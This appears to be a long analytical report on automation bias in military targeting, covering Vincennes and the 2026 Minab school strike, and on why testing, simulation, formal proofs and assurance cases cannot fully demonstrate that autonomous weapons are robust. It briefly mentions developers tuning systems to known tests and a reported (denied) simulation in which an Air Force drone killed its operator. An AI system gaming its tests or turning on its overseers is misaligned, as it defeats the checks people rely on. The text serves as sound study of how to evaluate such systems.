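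This result doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2024, because the robot's answers were random. But the task left people very unsure of what they had seen, and nobody told them that the answers were random. Changing one's mind is often sensible when an adviser is usually right. This makes supervision difficult more generally, because a person who rightly defers to accurate software will improve the average result but will not catch the errors that remain.

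### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The captain authorised the attack, and the ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

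Before the shootdown, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. These findings suggest almost the opposite of the popular account, which treats the shootdown as an example of automation bias. P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009), for instance, describes a crew who trusted the computer over the evidence.

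The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive system, but the ship's data recordings are stronger evidence than the crew's memories. The display design probably added to the crew's confusion. The large shared screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number, and the old number later belonged to a descending American aircraft. Some later analysts think someone looked up the old number and reported the wrong aircraft's altitude.

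The crew thus had the authority to hold fire, a few minutes to decide and correct information on board, but they misread that information. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly argue that software using the recorded flight path might not have fired. But software can also mistake a friendly aircraft's flight path for an attack, as the Patriot that shot down the Tornado did.

### The school in Minab

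The people who planned the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 had outdated records that listed it as a military site. Because a school doesn't move, they could in principle have had far more time to notice the error than the crew of the Vincennes had. EconoTimes, relaying Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the Maven Smart System had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

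The public record establishes little about AI's role in the attack. Maven reportedly recommended the site, but Bloomberg described the system as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This describes how the tools normally work and does not show that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

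Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about AI's role. According to Bloomberg, senior Pentagon officials planned in October to delay publishing the inquiry's findings until after the midterm elections.

Other reports suggest a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN story in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Under existing procedure, officers were expected to check older target data against newer imagery, according to the New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

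Bloomberg's sources suggest that some staff believed the software too readily, while CNN's suggest that some officials disregarded its warnings. Both could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies. Training might make staff more sceptical of recommendations, but it would do little about officials who see a warning and proceed anyway. For those cases, the software could block a target from being passed on until someone had recorded a new check.

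In September, UN-commissioned human rights experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including the one on Minab (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). Their finding concerned the state's conduct and did not establish what the software contributed.

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their testimony is expert opinion, not measurement, but it agrees with the experimental finding that people can approve a decision without being able or willing to check it.

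### Training and interface design

Supervision can improve if people practise with a machine that fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though not completely. The experiment was small, but it supports the Army's decision after 2003 to teach Patriot crews to question the system.

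Holding people responsible for the quality of their decisions also helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An army that judged its reviewers by how many targets they approved per hour would give them the wrong incentive.

Interface designers can make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these interfaces less, and soldiers under fire have more reason to resent a delay.

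According to Dietterich, who cites Scharre, the US Navy adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations on Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shootdown. Such organisations let anyone halt operations, which makes it easier for a junior sailor to challenge a mistaken report. Dietterich also suggests that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence and inattention, with the power to stop operations. That might help in a control room, but it would add another detector that can fail.

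After the Minab strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI could catch a school listed as a base by comparing the records with recent satellite images, but if it only compares two databases that share the same outdated entry, it could repeat the error, and staff might take the match as confirmation.

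These remedies need time and people. Dietterich thinks a police force could handle false face-recognition matches if staff carefully checked every alert, but that a single officer confronting someone believed to be armed could not. He concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation using it cannot achieve high reliability. By that standard, a supervisor with several minutes and a separate camera might be a real safeguard for a slow loitering munition, but an infantry soldier watching a dozen fast drones would not be.

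## Why testing alone cannot demonstrate robustness

Training methods, detectors, monitors and supervisors make a weapon safer only if they work in a real war, and the usual way to find out is to test them. Tests reveal many faults that nobody would otherwise find. But according to a well-known argument, no feasible amount of testing can show that an autonomous weapon is robust. The argument rests on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection. There are too many situations to test. Dangerous failures are so rare that a few hundred trials reveal little about them. Trials are informative only if they resemble real use, and nobody can sample a future war. The software also changes after the tests.

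### Trillions of combinations

Testers of an ordinary aircraft can rely on the pilot to notice a storm or an unexpected vehicle and adjust, but testers of an autonomous weapon have to check that the software does this. In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense lists factors such as sun angle, vegetation, wildlife, friendly troops and enemy actions, and estimates that such factors can combine in billions to trillions of ways.

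If 20 factors affect an autonomous weapon's decisions and each has five levels, such as five strengths of rain, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator running 1,000 scenes a second would need about 3,000 years to run them all. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, concluded that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system could face.

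If failures usually depend on only a few factors, however, testers can use combinatorial testing instead of trying every combination. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 4,750 pairings to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, one for each pair of factors, so 25 tests could in theory be enough. Practical designs need only a few dozen. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST studied failures of ordinary software and found that most needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

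A few dozen tests cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations when a failure depends on more factors. Any five of the factors can combine in 3,125 ways, so 50 tests cover at most 1.6% of those combinations. According to Hawley, the F/A-18 shootdown required three conditions at once, so tests that covered every pair of conditions could have missed it.

Testers who divide a factor into levels can also miss failures between those levels. A detector might work in light and heavy rain but fail in moderate rain. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 30-tonne one, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers cannot assume this kind of continuity in software, which fails on particular combinations of events and not simply when some stress becomes too great. The Department of Defense cites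 sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

The more basic limit is that combinatorial tests cover only the factors on the testers' list. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recalls the F-22 fighters whose computers crashed at the International Date Line. A test plan that covered every combination of weather, altitude and speed would not have found this fault unless the testers had thought to include the date line.

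Engineers can make the list longer by analysing the design. In system-theoretic process analysis, they draw a diagram of which parts of a system control which others. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it lasted too long. The Department of Defense describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. This is good evidence that analysis finds issues that standard reviews miss, but it doesn't show how many the team also missed.

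### Rare failures need many trials

Suppose a weapon has a true failure rate of *p* and goes through *n* independent trials. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want to know how high *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising, by convention less than 5% likely. They therefore solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the same as *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

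When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. An unreliable weapon can pass a smaller test by luck. For example, a weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure.

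If each trial used up a munition costing $20,000, then 30,000 trials would cost $600 million. The trials must also be independent. Recognising the same truck in 30,000 frames of one video is closer to one trial than to 30,000. If failures depend mainly on the terrain, 1,000 flights over each of 30 sites may provide little more evidence than 30 trials.

In a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as existing traffic. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Car companies can accumulate the miles by carrying passengers, but a weapon has no peaceful everyday use in which it makes real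 attack decisions.

Testing against stricter standards would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

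But weapons do not usually have to meet that standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because users also need protection from the enemy. A weapon may also make far fewer critical decisions than a flight computer, which processes about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could in theory test it to their standard in 16 days. They warned that slower systems usually need more time per input, and that testers must also check whether each answer is right.

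Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Thirty thousand trials are feasible for a classifier that only has to label stored images, but not for a complete weapon that has to fly.

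### Prior evidence and targeted tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example that an earlier version worked well or that the manufacturer has a good record. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the result of each trial.

The results depend heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that for an observer who starts with almost no knowledge, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours after running for *t*₀ hours without a failure is

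*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours must have believed it almost as firmly before the test.

A good record with earlier systems gives only limited assurance about a new one. If all *n* systems produced by a method have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight systems. An army could count 20,000 failure-free trials of an earlier weapon towards the 30,000 it needs, but only if the new weapon is similar in every way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

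Testers can reduce the number of trials far more by testing where failures are likely. Suppose they know that a weapon can fail only in fog, and that 1% of its decisions will be made in fog. To show that its overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need only show that it fails in fewer than 1% of foggy cases, which takes 300 trials without a failure instead of 30,000.

The saving of 29,700 trials depends on assuming that the weapon fails only in fog. If it also fails when snow covers the roads, the 300 trials in fog will not reveal that. Targeted tests are very good at finding suspected faults, but they are evidence of a low overall failure rate only if the testers suspected every fault.

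Developers can also keep testing and fix each fault as they find it. This works well at first, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear early. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

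### Sampling a war that has not happened

These calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which armies will use the weapon. Suppose a munition errs in 0.1% of its decisions in open country and 2% of those in towns. If 95% of the trials take place in open country, testers will measure an error rate of about 0.2%. In a war where 80% of the decisions take place in towns, the rate will be about 1.6%, roughly eight times as high.

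Testers who have measured the rates in both town and country can recalculate the overall rate for any mixture of the two, but not for a kind of place or a trick they never tested. More trials of the same sort would only make the estimate for the wrong mixture more precise.

Militaries also change how they use weapons. Engineers designed the GBU-12, an American laser-guided bomb, to hit fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects similar changes with autonomous systems. An aircrew can try out a new technique and notice problems, but with an autonomous weapon, testers would have to show that the software works when the weapon is used in a new way.

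A manufacturer can also end up designing for the test. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues note in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) that carmakers know the procedures of Europe's main crash-test programme in advance. A developer could tune a driverless system to react to the standard dummies without making it react to pedestrians in other clothes. Newer European rules reduce this problem by setting requirements for a range of conditions and letting authorities retest cars already on the market.

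An army could do the same by keeping its test scenes secret and changing them often. It could also pay a team to act as the enemy, much as the Marines did when they somersaulted past DARPA's detector. A good team would find many weaknesses, but if it found none, the army would learn only that this team had failed with the ideas and time it had. A real opponent might capture several of the weapons and study them for a year. Wood acknowledges that testing military systems is never really complete, because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine them.

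Test results are much weaker evidence of robustness for some weapons than for others. A ship's gun defends against missiles that must fly fast towards the ship to do damage, so the opponent has fewer ways to surprise it. Soldiers trying to avoid a drone in a town can change their clothes, vehicles, routes and timing after the drone has passed its tests.

### Simulation

Simulation is the most promising answer to the shortage of trials. Simulated munitions cost almost nothing, nobody gets hurt, and many computers can run trials at once. Testers can also stage events that would be too dangerous on a range, such as a crowd running in front of a target.

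Developers use domain randomisation to vary training images, and testers can use it to vary test scenes. They can also randomly vary the weapon itself, for example by adding camera noise or slowing a control surface's response. This produces far more scenes than they could write by hand, including combinations they would not have thought of. But it varies only the properties they choose, within the ranges they set.

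Random scenes are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so testers also use automated search. Suppose a detector recognises a vehicle from nearby but not from 10 kilometres away, and testers want to find the distance at which it starts to fail. Checking every 100 metres would take 100 runs. If they start in the middle and keep halving the interval that contains the change, they need only seven.

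When there are many factors to vary, search software typically fits a simple statistical model to the first results, predicts where the outcome changes fastest, and runs the next simulations there. It can also look for cases in which the weapon behaves very differently from the rest. Both techniques work best when similar scenes produce similar results. If a failure occurs only in one small, isolated set of conditions, earlier results cannot guide the search towards it.

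The Department of Defense recommends alternating between simulated and live tests. Testers first run huge numbers of cheap simulations and set aside conditions in which the system obviously succeeds or fails. They then use expensive live trials for the informative cases that remain. If the live results differ from the simulated ones, they look for a flaw in the simulation, fix it and rerun the simulations.

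This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but a simulation may never match reality closely enough to replace live trials. Let *p*_sim be the failure rate in simulation, and let *d* be the share of situations in which the weapon would pass in simulation but fail in reality. Then

real failure rate ≤ *p*_sim + *d*.

Thirty million simulated runs without a failure would show that *p*_sim is below about 1 in 10 million, but they would not put any limit on *d*. To show that *d* is below 1 in 10,000, testers would have to match about 30,000 live trials with simulated ones and find no such mismatch. By the rule of three, they would have needed the same number of live trials without the simulation.

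Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the "reality gap". It arises partly because simulated mud and smoke may not quite match what a real camera would record, and partly because the behaviour of people and other machines is harder to model. Some decision software also works properly only in real time, so it behaves less realistically when testers speed it up.

Reviewing their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They argued that the main doubt then concerns the software that runs the tests and the "oracle", which decides whether each result was correct. For a simulated weapon, the oracle may be a label that marks each figure as a fighter or a civilian, and wrong labels make the test results wrong. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends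 on the system and the evidence available, and they rejected the common reading of their 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit.

### A test with bystanders

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) presents a DARPA-funded system for simulated military testing. It scores how well autonomous machines follow ethical and legal principles. A user describes a mission in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into settings for a realistic simulator, and other software generates many variations of the scene.

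The researchers tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for military assets such as a mobile radar. It flew to an area named in an intelligence report and swept back and forth. Before it identified or engaged a target, it needed a sufficiently confident detection, views from several angles and the same label in consecutive images. The researchers ran it in 215 configurations, varying its direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were present and how close they were.

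The researchers scored the drone by breaking five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 measurable behaviours. For example, the drone passes one of these if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the images that show one. Each behaviour also has a difficulty from 0 to 100. If several factors affect a behaviour, the easiest one sets its difficulty, so a drone that succeeds in thick fog but no rain gets no credit for the fog.

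The drone recognised both military objects and civilian bystanders well and usually completed its mission. But it often failed to refrain from marking targets when bystanders were near, even at low difficulty levels. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

This result is more useful than an overall success rate would have been. The drone detected the bystanders but did not take them into account, so a better camera or classifier would not have corrected the fault. The finding also probably does not depend much on how realistic the simulated images were. In this respect, a failure in simulation can be more informative than a success. The drone's success at recognising vehicles is weaker evidence, because real vehicles may be harder to recognise than simulated ones.

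These scores can mislead, though. The easiest factor sets a scene's difficulty, so a "low-difficulty" scene may have been hard in every other respect. A drone's difficulty score also ignores the behaviours it failed. The share it passed is reported separately, so a manufacturer who advertised only the difficulty score could make a worse drone look better. In the researchers' worked example, a drone that passes two behaviours with difficulties of 30 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easier one, its score rises to 80, while the share it passed falls from 100% to 50%.

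The test involved one fairly simple drone and needed a great deal of expert work to define the behaviours. The simulation also could not test whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware resists tampering. Even if the drone had spared the bystanders in all 215 configurations, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 1.4% on the failure rate, assuming independent runs.

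REBAR found the fault because its designers had thought of bystanders. That supports Wood's defence of testing, written after news outlets reported that an Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The Air Force denied that the simulation took place. Wood argued that even if it had, the testers would have been doing their job, because tests are meant to find such behaviour before anyone deploys the weapon. If every published failure leads to calls to cancel a project, developers have a reason to hide failures or avoid the tests that would reveal them. A weapon with no recorded failures may therefore be good, or its developers may have tested it gently.

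### Software that changes after the test

A test result applies to the version tested. Developers may change a weapon's software every few weeks, especially in a war where the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. The Department of Defense lists rapid configuration changes among the things that make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. But after the first operational tests, testers must also check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features. A new operating state needs its own tests, and some changes may require testers to examine the whole system again.

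If a weapon fails on trial 25,000 and engineers correct the fault, testers may still count the first 24,999 trials, provided the correction affected nothing else. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much harm it could do. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the corrected software for a long time without failure.

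Some systems could also keep learning after deployment, though this is not yet widespread. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could cause problems in a desert. Such a system may also forget its training for rare but important situations, because it learns mostly from common ones. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, point out that testers would then have to predict how well the system will work after changes it might undergo, as well as in its current state.

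Developers have two good ways to address this. They can run regression tests, which repeat the old tests on every new version, and they can freeze the software so that it does not learn in the field.

Regression tests need few resources if they run on stored images, and they catch many accidental changes. But a lower error count can hide new mistakes. Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images, and its retrained version makes 150. The new version may have corrected 120 old errors and added 70 new ones. If the 70 include most of the ambulances in the test set, the update has made the weapon more dangerous. Testers have to compare the two versions' errors one by one, and they can do so only for images in their collection.

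Freezing the software prevents untested changes, and it is the obvious choice for a ship's gun whose targets change slowly. But when a drone used against soldiers runs frozen software, any disguise the enemy finds that fools it will keep working until the next update. The army then has to choose between software with a long test record that the enemy has learned to fool and new software with hardly any record.

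### Fewer people to check

More updates mean more tests, but the United States has cut staff at the office that oversees them. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation decides what further testing a changed weapon needs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions.

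The order reduced the number of people outside the army, navy and air force who can question a test plan or notice that all the trials took place in good weather. It did not directly reduce the number of trials, because those services carry out most operational tests themselves. Automated tests can replace some of this work, but someone still has to decide whether the simulated scenes resemble the war the army expects.

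### How much of the argument survives

With enough money, armies could overcome much of the difficulty with three of the premises by testing the combinations that matter most, running tens of thousands of trials to verify modest failure rates, and retesting each new version. Money cannot solve the sampling problem, because testers cannot sample what an opponent will do after studying the weapon. Simulation does not solve it either, since its designers have to guess how the opponent will respond.

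Testing can therefore support only the claim that a particular version fails less often than a stated rate in conditions like those of the tests. Those conditions may include most of what a defensive gun will encounter on the open sea, but not most of what a drone that targets people will encounter in a city. In that case, even a large number of trials without a failure would give a false sense of security. The Department of Defense accepts that no single method produces enough evidence, and advises testers to combine trials with mathematical analysis and monitoring.

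## Proofs, assurance cases and monitoring after deployment

Developers can add other kinds of evidence to fill the gaps that testing leaves. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, internal records can show why a weapon made a decision, and monitoring can reveal failures after testing ends. An assurance case combines such evidence into one argument that a weapon is acceptable for a stated use.

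### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a neural network *N*, engineers choose a region *X* of possible inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. A program then tries to prove that

for every *x* in *X*, *N*(*x*) is in *Y*.

It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in *X* with an unacceptable output) or run out of time.

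The classic example is ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table that took over 2 gigabytes of memory, according to *Reluplex* (2017), so developers trained neural networks to replace it. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes the 45 networks, each with five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. For example, a network should always rate "clear of conflict" well when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. According to *Vehicle* (2022), *Reluplex* introduced one of the first programs able to prove properties like this.

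Such programs combine quick estimates with splitting into cases. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each *h* can reach 1, so a quick estimate shows only that *y* is at most 2. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1.5.

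Each neuron can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good estimates let the program settle large groups of cases at once. The tool that won the 2025 competition for such programs uses this method.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems set there. These four show the range:

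| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter controller | 275 | 6 | The simulated aircraft settles into stable flight |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same after slight changes to one, some or all pixels |

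The tools attempted networks of these sizes but didn't necessarily find a proof every time. Size is also a poor guide to usefulness, since the two vision transformers were right on only about 60% of ordinary test images. For the problem closest to a weapon's camera, the organisers used a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2, with images only 52 pixels wide and a much smaller network at its core. Large vision-language models typically have billions of parameters.

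To prove that a controller will bring a quadcopter to steady flight, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. If they can show that it falls at every step until the aircraft reaches steady flight, the aircraft must settle down. In the competition's quadcopter problem, the model of flight physics was itself a small neural network trained to imitate a quadcopter, so the proof applies to a real quadcopter only as far as the imitation is accurate.

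### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that they would take much less work with AI, because a small, trustworthy program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so an AI can keep trying after mistakes.

Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal has key security properties. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

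The proofs still depend on assumptions that the checker cannot test. Signal's proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour, and people guided the AI that wrote the property definitions. Claude's proofs show that a program will not crash, misuse memory or fail its own internal checks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points to the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they assume a simplified model of the computer. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company sells that expertise, but the Signal project supports their point.

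Weapon developers could use these methods on the hand-written parts of a weapon's software, such as its timer, its boundary check and its response to an order to stop. The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows how much a proof's usefulness depends on its assumptions. An attempt to prove that the battery's clock stayed accurate however long it ran would have failed, and so exposed the defect. But the Army expected the battery to run for only a few hours at a time. The clock lost about 0.003 seconds an hour, so a proof that assumed an eight-hour limit could have succeeded, and it would not have applied once the battery had run for 100 hours.

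### No formula for a civilian

The property that matters most is that the weapon never attacks a civilian:

for every image *x* that shows a civilian, *N*(*x*) is not "attack".

To prove this, a program needs a mathematical description of every image that shows a civilian. "More than ten kilometres away" is easy to write as a condition on one number, but nobody can write "shows a civilian" as a condition on millions of pixel values. That is why engineers train a model to recognise people.

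Researchers usually prove the weaker claim that a model's answer for a particular photograph, labelled by a person, stays the same when each colour value changes by no more than a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of its range. Even a million such proofs for photographs of civilians would prove nothing about a new photograph of a civilian, which would differ from all of them by far more than that.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images, and the proof covers every image that network can make within certain settings. One problem in the 2025 competition used generated pictures of a vehicle ahead at a given distance, and another used handwritten digits slanted by varying amounts. These changes are more natural than pixel noise, but if the generator never produces an image of a farmer carrying a rake, the proof doesn't cover that case. Using a second classifier to define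 "civilian" doesn't help either, because engineers would prove only that the two classifiers agree.

Proofs can cover where a weapon flies, how long it searches and whether it follows its programmed rules, but they can't yet cover whether it has recognised its target correctly. Even a perfect description of a target's appearance would not be enough for that, because a person's legal status also depends on conduct and context.

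### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes that testers examine how a system reaches its decisions as well as the outcomes. It divides a decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. All three steps use the system's world model, which is its stored description of its surroundings and itself. A world model can be incorrect, or correct but incomplete. A self-driving car that doesn't record the temperature may brake badly on ice even though everything it records is true.

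Suppose a loitering munition flies over an ambulance in a test and holds fire, so the test counts as a success. But the munition's records show that it classified the ambulance as a military truck and held fire only because the ambulance was 200 metres outside the permitted area. On the next mission, a commander moves the boundary 300 metres further out, and the munition attacks. A tester who saw only the outcome of the test would not have known about the misclassification.

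In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means building in tools that record sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and how it reached each decision. Testers can then trace a failure to a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, insufficient training data or a faulty sensor.

A model can label vehicles correctly for the wrong reason, and a simple log won't always reveal this. If 95% of the military trucks on a test range stand on mud and 95% of the civilian trucks on tarmac, a model that labels every truck on mud "military" and every truck on tarmac "civilian" will be right 95% of the time, and its log will contain nothing suspicious. After a week of rain, when every truck stands on mud, it will label all the civilian trucks military. To discover this in advance, testers have to edit the images,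 for example by putting a civilian truck on mud, and see whether the label changes. Researchers removed the vehicles from radar images and exposed the same weakness in a network that had been recognising them.

Diagnosing a fault also shows whether engineers can correct it. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion. If it misses fast vehicles, something is broken and engineers can repair it. If it misses slow ones, engineers can make it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms in the wind. If it misses a stationary vehicle that looks just like its background, perhaps no design with that sensor would work.

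They also discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Before the official inquiry had finished, they listed possible explanations: the software might have mistaken her for a harmless object, misjudged her position, wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way, or left the response to the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier movements each time, a fault that a better camera would not have corrected.

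Such records are harder to get from a small weapon, which has little room for extra equipment. Even with good records, testers need to know what a correct internal picture would look like, and a machine's may not resemble a person's. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that the data could overwhelm analysts and that some AI components may remain unexplained. It also notes a lack of resources for applying the method.

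### An assurance case for a loitering munition

An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system. Kapusta and colleagues suggest claiming that the system will do its job, under stated conditions, without creating unacceptable risks. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false.

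A munition might, for example, search ten square kilometres of farmland for missile launchers. The main claim in its assurance case might be that, in daylight searches of up to 20 minutes, it will attack a civilian vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The munition stays inside the area | A proof about the boundary monitor, and test flights under jamming | Jamming may shift its estimated position further than the proof assumes |
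| It stops searching after 20 minutes | A proof about the timer's code, and hardware tests | The clock itself may fail |
| **It does not mistake civilian trucks for launchers (weakest link)** | 3,000 independent trials without a mistake | Trucks in the war may look different from those in the trials |
| It will meet about five civilian trucks | Aerial images taken an hour before launch | Refugees may have started using the farm road |

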